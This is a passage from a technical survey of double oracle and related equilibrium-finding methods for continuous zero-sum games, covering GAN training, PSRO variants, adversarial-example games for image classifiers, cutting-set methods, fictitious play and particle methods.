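6. Stop if neither new network improves on the restricted equilibrium by more than ε. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each oracle call on image data lasts one epoch, a single pass through the training set. The published pseudocode runs the stopping test after solving the enlarged table. By then the new networks are part of the restricted game, and no strategy in that game can beat its equilibrium. The test is informative only if it uses the mixtures that the new networks were trained against.

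Storing every network soon fills the memory, so the paper offers two ways to reduce memory use. The first deletes the networks with the lowest probability once a player has more than ten. The second, continual learning, keeps one network per player and stores only its current and previous weights, so the payoff table is at most 2 × 2. It also penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to the previous version, to slow forgetting.

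On a toy data set with eight clusters, an ordinary GAN found six after 20,000 epochs, while DO-GAN with pruning found all eight in fewer than 5,000. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, pruning raised the ordinary GAN's inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, from 1.04 to 1.39. The table shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and CelebA contains faces.

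| Base network | CIFAR-10: alone | Pruning | Continual learning | CelebA: alone | Pruning | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 71.44 | 31.44 | 26.93 | – | – | – |
| DCGAN | 37.66 | 22.25 | 21.50 | 10.92 | 7.11 | 7.16 |
| SNGAN | 25.50 | 18.20 | 19.57 | 7.62 | 6.92 | 6.74 |
| SGAN | 24.83 | 16.56 | 16.07 | 6.98 | 6.32 | 6.30 |

Double oracle improved every score, but some of the improvement came from the continual-learning penalty used with it. When Aung and colleagues added the penalty to DCGAN without double oracle, its FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 37.66 to 25.51, about three quarters of the total gain. SGAN's FID of 24.83 was from epoch 300, and by epoch 500 it had fallen to 21.28. Double oracle still had a lower FID and took less time, at 119 GPU-hours with pruning against 143 for SGAN's 500 epochs.

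Image generation has since moved largely to other methods, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. They also assess the generated images rather than exploitability, and the paper does not report how much a newly trained opponent could gain against the final mixtures.

### Which steps leave the theorem's conditions

| Condition of the theorem | DO-GAN |
|---|---|
| Compact strategy sets | No stated limit on the weights |
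| Exact payoffs | Estimates from a few batches |
| Exact equilibrium of the restricted game | Met for the estimated table, by linear programming |
| Exact best responses | One epoch of gradient training from random weights |
| Populations that only grow | At most about ten networks, or two versions of one |

The first two departures are easy to repair or measure, since a user can limit the weights and draw more samples. But sampling error affects the stopping test, because the tolerance on CelebA was only 0.00005. For payoffs between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about three billion samples to guarantee that precision in one entry with 95 per cent confidence.

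Local training is a more serious problem, because when a run stops, we know only that one more epoch of training did not help. Continual learning departs further from computing a best response, because its generator minimises the loss plus a penalty for changing, so even a perfect optimiser would not return one.

Discarding strategies can prevent convergence even when everything else is exact. Suppose two players run double oracle on rock-paper-scissors and delete every strategy that has zero probability in the restricted equilibrium. Both start with rock and add paper. Paper beats rock, so rock has zero probability and they delete it. They add scissors and delete paper, then add rock and delete scissors, and so on forever, with a gap of 2 in every round. Step 2 of the proof for compact sets assumes that no such deletion happens.

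Aung and colleagues saw the same behaviour on the toy data. With a limit of five networks per player, the algorithm kept adding and deleting networks and never converged. With a limit of ten, it took 0.56 GPU-hours, and with 15 it took 1.00. They describe the deleted networks as weakly dominated, meaning never better than some alternative, but a network can have a low probability in one restricted equilibrium without being weakly dominated in the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock has zero probability at equilibrium when only rock and paper are available, but becomes necessary once scissors is added.

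A simple remedy is to stop deleting at some point. The theorem allows any finite starting populations, so with exact oracles it applies from the last deletion onwards.

### The extension to architecture search

*DO-GAN* fixes the architecture and trains only the weights. *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets the oracle choose the architecture too. Each search trains a large network that contains many possible architectures. The algorithm extracts the most promising ones, keeps those that do best against the other player, and retrains the stored networks one after another. It solves the payoff table and prunes as before.

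With up to five stored networks per player, the full method reached an FID of 8.93 on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.87 for the architecture search it builds on. Most of this gain does not require repeated oracle calls, since a version that searched once, extracted five generators and retrained them together, using equilibrium probabilities and one discriminator, reached 9.06. On TinyImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset, the full method reached 11.18, the architecture search 15.10 and the single-search version 12.36, so the full method improved more on the single-search version there.

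The paper also used the framework to train image classifiers against attacks. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier labelled 57.2 per cent of images correctly under a 100-step gradient attack, compared with 52.8 per cent for the best earlier method tested.

Choosing among finitely many architectures is compatible with the theorem, because a finite union of compact sets is compact. But the theorem no longer applies if the stored networks are retrained, because their payoffs change after they enter the table, and a strategy that an earlier equilibrium relied on may no longer exist.

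### Smaller populations and merged networks

Recent work on PSRO has a strong practical reason to keep populations small, which is the number of games needed to fill the payoff table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count these games in *Simulation-Free PSRO*. If two players each add a hundredth policy and every pairing takes 1,000 games, the 199 new pairings need 199,000 games, while training one best response usually takes about 10,000.

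The method keeps a fixed-size window of policies. It fills the table with results recorded while the new policy trains, instead of in a separate step, so the table is rough because the policy keeps changing. It then uses the table to rank the policies in groups and removes the weakest member of the lowest group. It doesn't simply remove the policy with the lowest average, because that policy may be the only one that beats a dominant opponent.

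Liu and colleagues found that the window lowered exploitability compared with existing methods that also skip the simulations. One reason they give is that with fewer opponents, a fixed training budget allows more practice against each. A small population can thus improve an inexact oracle, even though the theorem requires populations that only grow. But if every good mixture needs more policies than the window holds, longer training will not produce one.

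Merging policies is another way to save memory. *Fusion-PSRO* (2024) averages the weights of the policies with the highest equilibrium probabilities. As the two copies of f(x) = x showed, the averaged network can behave unlike any of the originals. This does little harm here, because the method uses the average only as the starting point for training the next best response and keeps the original policies in the population.

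A riskier approach is to replace the population altogether. *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) stores one generator network that turns a short code into the weights of a policy. Each strategy is a code, so adding one requires storing only a few numbers instead of a whole network. To find a new strategy, the method tests a pool of candidate codes in simulated games and picks a promising one. It then retrains the generator so that its policies score better, with a penalty for departing from how they played before.

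In a pursuit game, the method's memory use stayed at about 1,250 MB over 100 iterations, while PSRO's grew to more than 2,350 MB, and the method was about six times faster. In Kuhn poker, its exploitability after 40 iterations was 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the next best method. This is still far from equilibrium, as double oracle with exact best responses brings exploitability to about zero in the same game.

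Retraining the generator changes every stored strategy at once, so step 2 of the proof doesn't hold for this method either. Sharma and colleagues bound exploitability by the sum of four errors: the changing payoffs, the sampling noise, the choice of code and the generator's failure to produce a best response. But like the bound for virtual double oracle, theirs covers only deviations to strategies already stored.

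In some games, the term for the generator's failure cannot shrink to zero either, because it compares the new policy with a separate best response to each opponent in the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a draw 1/2, a player who knew the opponent's move would always earn 1, while any single strategy earns 1/2 on average against the equilibrium mixture. The term is therefore at least 1/2 at the exact equilibrium, even with a perfect generator.

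A merged network of fixed size cannot reproduce every set of K networks exactly once K is large enough. To do so, it would need at least as many possible weight settings as there are combinations of K different functions, so its size would have to grow with K. The construction by Gidel and colleagues uses K times the weights. A smaller network can succeed only if the policies have much in common, and Sharma and colleagues list the generator's capacity among the limits of their method. The same constraint applies to a network that holds a mixed strategy without any population, such as the randomized policy networks in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), which turn random noise directly into actions.

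## When the strategies are perturbations of an input

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and still mislabel an adversarial example, a copy whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice. Building a classifier that resists these changes is a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker moves each input within a small ball around it to cause errors.

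Let the inputs be x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N. The attacker chooses a perturbation a_i of size at most r for each input, the defender chooses a classifier θ, and the attacker receives the average loss

$$u(a,\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta,\,x_i+a_i,\,y_i)$$

The size of a perturbation is usually the largest change to any one pixel value, so the ball of radius r is a box. Most experiments on CIFAR-10 set r to 8/255, or 8 brightness levels.

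### One best response made of 50,000 small ones

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so one attacker strategy has about 154 million coordinates. But each perturbation appears in only one term of the sum, so the attacker can maximise each term separately against any mixture of classifiers. This replaces one problem in about 154 million dimensions with 50,000 problems in 3,072 dimensions each.

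The split makes random restarts far more effective. Suppose a search from a random start finds the best perturbation of an image half the time. One start per image almost never succeeds on all 50,000 images. But the attacker can keep the best result for each image, so after ten starts only about 49 images lack their best perturbation. If the loss counts errors, those images change the payoff by at most 0.001.

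The restricted game can also include more attacks than the attacker has stored. If the attacker has stored K perturbations of each of the N images, they can be recombined into Kᴺ complete attacks, much as XDO recombines plans. A linear program can allow all these combinations with only one extra variable per image, the loss on that image under its worst stored perturbation. With ten perturbations per image, the program has 500,000 constraints for these losses.

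Each small problem is still hard. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a local oracle with no error bound. It repeatedly moves every pixel value a short step in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result to the box. The best attack on a single linear classifier is easy to compute exactly, by moving each pixel value by r in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a mixture of linear classifiers. Each classifier errs where a linear inequality holds, so the best attack on an equal mixture satisfies as many of these inequalities as possible, which is a known NP-hard problem.

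### Counting errors breaks continuity

The defender cares about the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This loss is discontinuous wherever the predicted label changes, so the convergence theorem for compact strategy sets does not apply.

A small example shows that this matters. Let the only input be the number 0, with label "+". The attacker moves it to some a between 0 and 1, and the defender picks a threshold θ between 0 and 1 and answers "+" for inputs below θ. The attacker wins if a ≥ θ. This is the game from the section on existence. It has an equilibrium, but under double oracle with exact best responses the gap stays at 1 forever.

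The difficulty disappears if the defender has a fixed, finite list of classifiers. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) observes that a perturbation's effect then depends only on which classifiers it fools. With M classifiers there are at most 2ᴹ such sets, so against four networks the attacker has at most 16 distinct options per image. The game is effectively finite, so double oracle with exact best responses must stop.

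Most training instead uses a continuous surrogate, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. This restores continuity for a continuous network with bounded weights, but the equilibrium is then for the surrogate game rather than the original one.

The two losses can rank attacks differently. Suppose the defender mixes two classifiers equally and there are two possible labels. One perturbation lowers the probability of the right label to 0.51 in both classifiers, which causes no errors and gives an average cross-entropy of 0.67. Another lowers the probability to 0.40 in one classifier and leaves it at 0.95 in the other, which causes an error half the time but gives an average cross-entropy of only 0.48. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first perturbation.

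### Why a single classifier may not be enough

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that the game has no pure equilibrium if the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance moved. Such an attacker moves only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. After the attack, the strip on one side of the boundary contains almost no inputs of the class assigned to it, so the defender should relabel the strip, and the original attack is then no longer the best one.

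Without the penalty, a trivial pure equilibrium can exist. If the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every input towards the boundary, including inputs that cannot cross it. The best boundary stays where it was, and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

Pinot and colleagues also show that the defender can improve on any single classifier by mixing it with a second one, chosen as the best classifier against the best penalised attack on the first. If the weight on the first classifier is large enough, the mixture has a strictly lower penalised loss under the best attack than the first classifier alone. This resembles one round of double oracle, with a formula setting the defender's mixture.

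*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gain from randomizing with an example on a number line. Half of the inputs are at 0 with label "−", and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with label "+". The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier outputs "+" only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every input. If the defender chooses between them at random, the attacker can fool only one of them with an input at 0, and the error rate falls to 3/4.

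The gain depends on the defender having only these two classifiers. A classifier that always answers "−" has an error rate of 1/2 whatever the attacker does. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move every input to 0, where the two labels are equally common. If all classifiers are allowed, this example therefore has a pure equilibrium, and the defender does not need to mix. More generally, *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes, for many kinds of randomised classifier, a larger set of deterministic classifiers that contains one at least as robust.

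### The game has a value

Meunier and colleagues prove that the lower and upper values are equal when both players may randomise and the attacker incurs no penalty. The theorem assumes the loss is bounded and never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of inputs. The 0-1 loss of a continuous network meets the second condition if ties count as errors.

The theorem holds without a bound on the weights because compactness on the attacker's side is enough. The distributions of perturbed inputs that the attacker can produce form a compact convex set, and the average loss is linear in both players' mixtures. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to approach one. An exact equilibrium is guaranteed if the weights also lie in a compact set and the loss never jumps up at the limit of a sequence of classifiers. The 0-1 loss can fail the last condition, since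 classifiers that are correct by shrinking margins can converge to one that ties.

For a fixed list of L classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts only the defender's probabilities. Each step attacks the current mixture, measures every classifier's loss on the attacked inputs, and shifts probability away from classifiers with high losses. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the oracle's errors change each classifier's measured loss by at most δ, the best mixture found in T steps is within

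$$2\delta+2\sqrt{\frac{L}{T}}$$

of optimal. With ten classifiers, 4,000 steps bring the second term down to 0.1. On CIFAR-10 each of those steps requires 50,000 attacks, and PGD supplies no value for δ.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained the networks as well as the probabilities, a case the theorem does not cover. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images) by a little over one percentage point. Training two, three and four networks took about 4, 8 and 12 times as long as training one.

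*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents FRAT, a method for continuous weights. The defender trains several networks and shifts probability towards those with lower losses. The attacker adds random noise to each gradient step, so the resulting perturbation is random. Xie and colleagues reject earlier methods with guarantees for continuous strategies because those methods store every past strategy, and storing whole attacks on a large data set takes too much memory.

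They prove that the gap shrinks at a rate close to 1/T, where T is time, for an idealised version that runs continuously and keeps a whole distribution over networks. The loss must be bounded and Lipschitz, the weights must form a compact set without edges, and the starting distribution must cover all of it. To obtain this rate, the speed at which the networks change must fall like 1/T², so they hardly move over the whole run. Nearly all the progress comes from shifting probability between the initial networks. Four networks cannot cover a space with millions of dimensions, so we can infer little about the experiments from the theorem.

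### How better attacks lowered the claims

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks using a method they call boosted adversarial training (BAT). They reported that the mixture labelled 55 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, compared with 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained network. They attacked the mixture using PGD on its averaged loss.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack can fail even when a perturbation that fools one of the classifiers exists. The attack follows a weighted sum of the classifiers' gradients, and when the classifiers are vulnerable in different directions, the sum can point in a direction that fools none of them. The paper's own attack, ARC, works on one classifier at a time and keeps a change only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers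 with two labels, ARC provably finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists and all the classifiers are right on the original input.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images labelled correctly at r = 8/255. The stronger attack is ARC in the first three rows. In the other rows, which come from Xie and colleagues, it combines PGD on two different losses.

| Mixture | PGD on cross-entropy | Stronger attack | Single network |
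|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, two ResNet-20 networks | 61.1 | 40.7 | 45.7 |
| BAT, two ResNet-18 networks | 61.6 | 47.4 | 51.7 |
| Three networks trained to have different weaknesses | 43.4 | 14.9 | 45.7 |
| BAT, retested by Xie and colleagues | 53.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Meunier and colleagues' method, four networks | 50.4 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| FRAT, four networks | 52.1 | 49.4 | 47.6 |

Under the stronger attacks, every mixture except FRAT's was less robust than a single network. The 1.8-point lead is provisional because Xie and colleagues did not test FRAT's mixture with ARC.

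Simple arithmetic could have shown that the reported accuracy of 61.1 per cent was too high. The defender used the first network about 90 per cent of the time, and PGD on that network alone fooled it on 54.3 per cent of images. An attacker who ignored the second network would therefore have caused errors at least 49 per cent of the time, leaving an accuracy of at most 51 per cent. Any evaluation of a mixture should include attacks on each member separately, which take little computation.

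PGD was no more effective with ten random restarts, which left the same mixture with an accuracy of 63.0 per cent, slightly higher than before. The attack kept the restart with the highest average cross-entropy, which is not necessarily the one that causes the most errors.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper works out when mixing two classifiers can help. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. Mixing beats the better classifier exactly when P > |η₁ − η₂|. The best mixture is then half and half, with an error rate of

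$$\tfrac12\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$$

If both error rates are 0.5 and P is 0.1, mixing lowers the error to 0.45. BAT's second network is nearly always wrong under attack, so η₂ is close to 1 and the mixture's error cannot fall below about 0.5.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used this analysis to design BARRE, a training method that keeps every network reasonably robust. Under ARC, four ResNet-18 networks reached 52.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.7 for one, and five ResNet-20 networks reached 47.4, compared with 42.0 for one.

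The attack by Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre casts doubt on gains of this size. It adds classifiers to a target group one at a time, tries to fool the whole group at once with PGD, and keeps the new perturbation only if the mixture's error rises. On the more robust mixtures they tested, including BARRE's, it lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points more than ARC did. They conclude that a mixture is often no more robust than a single network.

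They also found that training with ARC or their own attack produced less robust mixtures than training with PGD. So a stronger oracle is useful for checking a finished mixture but may not be the best choice for training one.

### Adding worst cases one at a time

Some defenders do not need to mix. If the loss is convex in the defender's choice, averaging two choices is at least as good as randomising between them. The defender can then optimise over the full strategy set, and only the attacker needs a growing population. This one-sided version of double oracle is older than double oracle itself. Optimisation researchers call it an exchange method or a cutting-set method, and they use it for semi-infinite problems, which have finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints:

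$$\text{minimise } c^{\mathsf T}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,a)\le 0\ \text{ for every } a\in A$$

1. Choose a finite list of perturbations from A.
2. Find the best x that satisfies the constraints on the list.
3. Find the perturbation that violates the constraint most at this x.
4. If the violation is at most ε, stop. Otherwise add the perturbation to the list and go back to step 2.

Blankenship and Falk (1976) showed that if both sets are compact, the functions are continuous, and the algorithm solves steps 2 and 3 globally, then every limit of a subsequence of its solutions solves the full problem. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, prove convergence for convex problems when the worst-case search is exact.

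The packing argument used earlier for double oracle also shows that this method stops. When a solution violates a constraint by more than ε, the method adds that constraint, and every later solution satisfies it. If f is L-Lipschitz in x, every later solution is therefore more than ε/L away from the earlier one.

In a two-variable example, a linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ gives the input (2, 1) a score of 2w₁ + w₂. The defender chooses the weights to maximize this score, subject to the constraint that no perturbation of length 1 can change it by more than 1. The worst perturbation points in the same direction as the weight vector and changes the score by that vector's length, √(w₁² + w₂²), so the oracle can find it exactly. The method starts with the four perturbations along the axes, which only require each weight to be between −1 and 1.

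| Round | Weights | Score | Direction of worst perturbation | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 45° | 0.414 |
| 2 | (1, 0.414) | 2.414 | 22.5° | 0.082 |
| 3 | (0.848, 0.566) | 2.262 | 33.75° | 0.020 |
| 4 | (0.886, 0.474) | 2.246 | 28.1° | 0.005 |
| 5 | (0.905, 0.428) | 2.238 | 25.3° | 0.001 |

The true optimum is √5, or about 2.236, reached when the weights point in the direction of the input, at 26.6°. As in the polynomial game, the method turns into bisection, and each round divides the violation by about four. With ε = 0.001 it stops in round 6, although the packing bound allows more than four million.

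Every round also gives bounds on the answer. The score in the table is an upper bound, because the defender has faced only some of the constraints. Dividing the weights by their length gives new weights that satisfy all the constraints, so their score is a lower bound. The round 5 bounds place the optimum between 2.2355 and 2.2382. Mutapcic and Boyd derive such bounds for any convex problem in which some x strictly satisfies every constraint.

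With an inexact search, the upper bound remains valid, but the lower bound is lost and a solution may violate some constraints. Mutapcic and Boyd still report good solutions after about ten rounds in typical problems. *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming* (2013) extends the approach to constraints indexed by probability distributions, and *An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) combines it with branch and bound, which divides a hard worst-case search into smaller regions.

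Neural networks do not meet the conditions because nobody can find a global optimum over their weights in step 2. Ordinary adversarial training also discards each attack after using it, so later networks may become vulnerable to that attack again.

### Certified bounds from verification

A verifier can prove that no perturbation in the box changes a network's answer. This gives an upper bound on the attacker's best payoff, which an attack alone cannot provide. Suppose an attack fools the network on 450 of 1,000 images, a verifier proves 500 safe, and 50 remain undecided. The attacker's best payoff is then between 0.45 and 0.50, so the attack's error δ is at most 0.05.

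The simplest verifiers propagate ranges of values through the network. For a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, each term is at most 1, so this method gives an upper bound of 2. But the two terms can't both be positive, so the true maximum is 1. Treating negative and positive x separately gives the exact answer. Mixed-integer programming does this with a binary variable for each unit whose input can have either sign. With k such units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, although a good solver rules out most of them without examining them individually.

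Verifying each network in a mixture separately can give a loose bound on the error rate. If the attacker can fool either of two equally likely networks but not both at once, separate checks give a bound of 1, while the true maximum is 1/2. The verifier has to check whether a single perturbation can fool both.

In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) go further and verify the whole game for a fixed list of networks. Their method finds a randomised attack that causes a given expected loss against every network on the list, or proves that none exists. By the minimax theorem, the largest such loss is also the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee by choosing among those networks at random. Their prototype verified several ensembles of image classifiers, but they prove the problem is NP-hard.

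A certified gap needs a bound on the defender's side too. If the defender may use only a fixed list of networks, evaluating each one against the attacker's mixture gives the exact best response. If the defender may train any network, the easy lower bound on its error rate is zero. When the defender's mixture has a certified error rate of at most 0.50, the gap is then also at most 0.50. This bound is valid but too large to show that the pair of mixtures is near equilibrium.

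Large networks usually need a certificate that takes less computation than an exhaustive check. One option is to build the network to limit how quickly its output can change with the input. If the right label's score leads by m, and the lead changes by at most K per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the answer. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) uses a certificate of this kind for straight-line distance and leaves tighter certificates for boxes to future work.

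The difference is large in high dimensions. A corner of the CIFAR-10 box with r = 8/255 is a straight-line distance of 1.74 from the original image. A certificate for a distance of 128/255, a common choice in experiments, covers only boxes of up to about 2.3 brightness levels, so it gives no guarantee for the 8-level attacks in the table above.

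## Alternatives that adjust strategies instead of collecting them

Double oracle never changes a strategy after finding it, so in the polynomial game from the earlier sections, player 1's population approaches 1/5 but never contains it. Other methods adjust an average of past play, the positions of a fixed number of points, or the weights of a network that picks actions at random. Most of them need neither a best-response oracle nor a linear program, but their guarantees are weaker or apply only to idealised versions of the methods.

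### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's average play so far. If p_t and q_t are the averages after t rounds, player 1 finds a best response x_{t+1} to q_t and updates the average:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,(x_{t+1}-p_t)$$

Player 2 does the same with a best response to p_t. The method needs the same oracle as double oracle but no linear program. It does not reduce memory use, because the average contains every past response.

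Wang, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *DiffNash*, credit J. M. Danskin with proving in 1954 that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in continuous games. In 2006, Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin proved convergence for payoffs that are concave in player 1's strategy and convex in player 2's, by studying a version in which the averages move smoothly. The average payoff U is linear in both mixtures, which makes the argument short. Let b and c be best responses to q and p, and let p move towards b and q towards c:

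$$\frac{dp}{ds}=b-p,\qquad \frac{dq}{ds}=c-q$$

The gap is U(b, q) − U(p, c). The first term changes at the rate U(b, c) − U(b, q), and the second at the rate U(b, c) − U(p, c). Changes in b and c have no first-order effect because both are optimal. The gap therefore changes at the rate U(p, c) − U(b, q), which is minus the gap, so it shrinks like e^(−s). After t rounds of fictitious play, the next round moves each average 1/(t + 1) of the way to the best response, so t rounds correspond to s ≈ ln t, which would make the gap fall like 1/t. Real rounds are jumps, so this rate does not carry over, but Hofbauer and Sorin show that fictitious play still converges.

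Steven Perkins and David Leslie proved in 2014 that a randomised version of fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games with continuous actions. Player 1 draws x with density proportional to e^(U(x, q)/τ), where τ is called the temperature, instead of playing an exact best response. The limit is an equilibrium of the smoothed game, so it is biased relative to the original game for any positive τ.

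In practice, fictitious play is slow because old mistakes stay in the average. If both players start at 0 in the polynomial game, player 1's choices swing from 0.56 in round 5 to −0.43 in round 8. After eight rounds, the average play has a gap of 0.93, compared with 0.0003 for double oracle. Adam and colleagues also found double oracle faster in their experiments.

### Why plain gradient steps fail

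A particle method represents a mixed strategy by a fixed number of points and moves each point up or down the slope of its average payoff. Without further precautions, this can fail in two ways.

Points can circle the equilibrium. Suppose player 1 receives u(x, y) = xy, and each player has one point and takes steps of 0.1 times the slope. Player 1 adds 0.1y to x, and player 2 subtracts 0.1x from y. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so the pair spirals away from the equilibrium at (0, 0) until it reaches the edge of the strategy set.

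Points can also stop at a local optimum. In the two-peak game from the section on inexact best responses, any point that starts on the left half climbs to the lower peak and stays there, and adding more points on that side does not help.

### Noise: a global guarantee and its price

Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, add random noise to every step so that points can leave a local peak. With n points per player, step size s and independent standard normal noise ξ, the update is

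$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\frac{s}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x u(x_i,y_j)+\sqrt{2s\tau}\,\xi_i$$

Player 2's points move down their slopes with noise of the same size. In the limit of infinitely many points and infinitely small steps, this process has exactly one resting point:

$$p(x)\propto e^{U(x,q)/\tau},\qquad q(y)\propto e^{-U(p,y)/\tau}$$

These are the same smoothed responses as in randomised fictitious play. The density depends on the payoff at every strategy, so the process can't get stuck at a local optimum. At τ = 0.1 in the two-peak game, it puts less than 0.01 per cent of player 1's probability on the left half, wherever the points started.

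The noise that lets a point leave the lower peak also keeps it moving around the higher one. Near a smooth peak, the density is roughly a bell curve, and the average loss is τ/2 per coordinate, or about 0.05 here. If a strategy had 20 coordinates with two such peaks in each, the total loss would be about 1. Keeping the total at 0.05 would require τ = 0.005.

A lower temperature makes escape slower. The valley next to the lower peak is 1 deep, and the time to cross it grows like e^(1/τ). This factor is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 10⁸⁷ at τ = 0.005. A higher dimension therefore slows escape even if the valleys get no deeper, because it requires a lower temperature.

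Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove how low τ must be for the resting point to have a gap of at most ε. Suppose payoffs span a range of 1, the slope is at most 1, and ε = 0.1. If each strategy is a position on a circle of length 1, τ must be at most about 0.0043. If each strategy consists of ten such positions, τ must be at most about 0.0008. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove only that if the process converges, it converges to this point.

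In *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games*, Lu (2022) proved that gradient descent ascent converges at an exponential rate if one player moves sufficiently faster than the other. The payoff must be twice differentiable but need not be concave or convex. The strategy sets must be compact and have no edge, like a torus or a sphere.

The guaranteed rate contains a factor of about e^(−M/τ), where M is the largest absolute payoff. With payoffs between −1/2 and 1/2 and the temperature τ = 0.0043 above, this factor is about 10⁻⁵¹. The required ratio between the players' speeds is also exponential in 1/τ.

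Lu also removes the bias by lowering the temperature during the run, in proportion to 1/ln t. The gap then falls to zero, but the bound is only a constant times

$$\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}$$

This fraction is 0.19 at t = 10⁶ and 0.12 at t = 10¹². It does not reach 0.01 until t is about 10²⁸¹.

Both of Lu's results concern infinitely many points in continuous time. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that a large enough finite set of points follows the ideal process as closely as desired over any fixed period. Their result does not give the number of points needed, which matters when the period may be exponentially long.

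### Weighted points

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also study a method without noise, in which each point has a weight w_i as well as a position. Let q be player 2's current mixture, and let a and b be the speeds of the weights and positions:

$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{a\,U(x_i,q)}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{a\,U(x_k,q)}},\qquad x_i\leftarrow x_i+b\,\nabla_x U(x_i,q)$$

The weight update uses multiplicative weights, which can shift probability directly from a bad point to a distant good one, so no point has to move through the worse strategies between them.

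For any ε > 0, in the limit of infinitely many points, the time-averaged strategies reach a gap of at most ε at time 1/√(ab) if the starting distributions have positive density everywhere and b/a is small enough. Roughly, b/a must be at most (ε/C)², where C depends on the game and its dimension. By time 1/√(ab), a point has traveled at most √(b/a) times the largest slope, which is roughly at most ε/C times that slope. The theorem therefore covers a case where the points hardly move, so the initial points must already include good strategies. With finitely many points, this can require a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension.

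Moving the points helped far more in the experiments than the theorem suggests. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used random polynomial games on spheres and compared both methods with one that adjusts only the weights. After 30,000 steps, all three did similarly well in low dimensions, but the weights-only method did much worse in high dimensions. The method that moves points and adjusts weights had the lowest estimated gap throughout. The researchers estimated the gap by running gradient ascent from 2,000 random starts, so the figures are lower bounds. They did not test double oracle.

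### Fast convergence near the equilibrium

*An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Wang and Chizat, 2023) obtains a much faster rate by starting close to the equilibrium. Its method uses the same weights and positions but computes each step from the slopes at its destination instead of its starting point, which requires solving a small equation every time. An approximation called Mirror Prox needs less computation. It makes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and applies them from the original position. In the game u = xy with step size 0.1, this turns the outward spiral inward, so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per step instead of growing by 0.5 per cent.

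The method converges exponentially to the exact equilibrium under these conditions:

- The strategy sets are tori and the payoff's second derivatives do not change too fast.
- The equilibrium is unique and each player mixes finitely many strategies.
- Against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, only those strategies are best responses, and the payoff curves away from each of them.
- The starting mixtures are close enough to the equilibrium.

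Wang and Chizat prove the rate for the exact step and, in a simplified setting, for Mirror Prox. In their experiments, the ordinary step did not always converge.

A user can generally check the third condition only after finding the equilibrium. Requiring a unique equilibrium excludes some simple games. For example, suppose both players pick points on a circle and player 1 receives the squared distance between them. Any mixture whose average position is the centre is an equilibrium strategy, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

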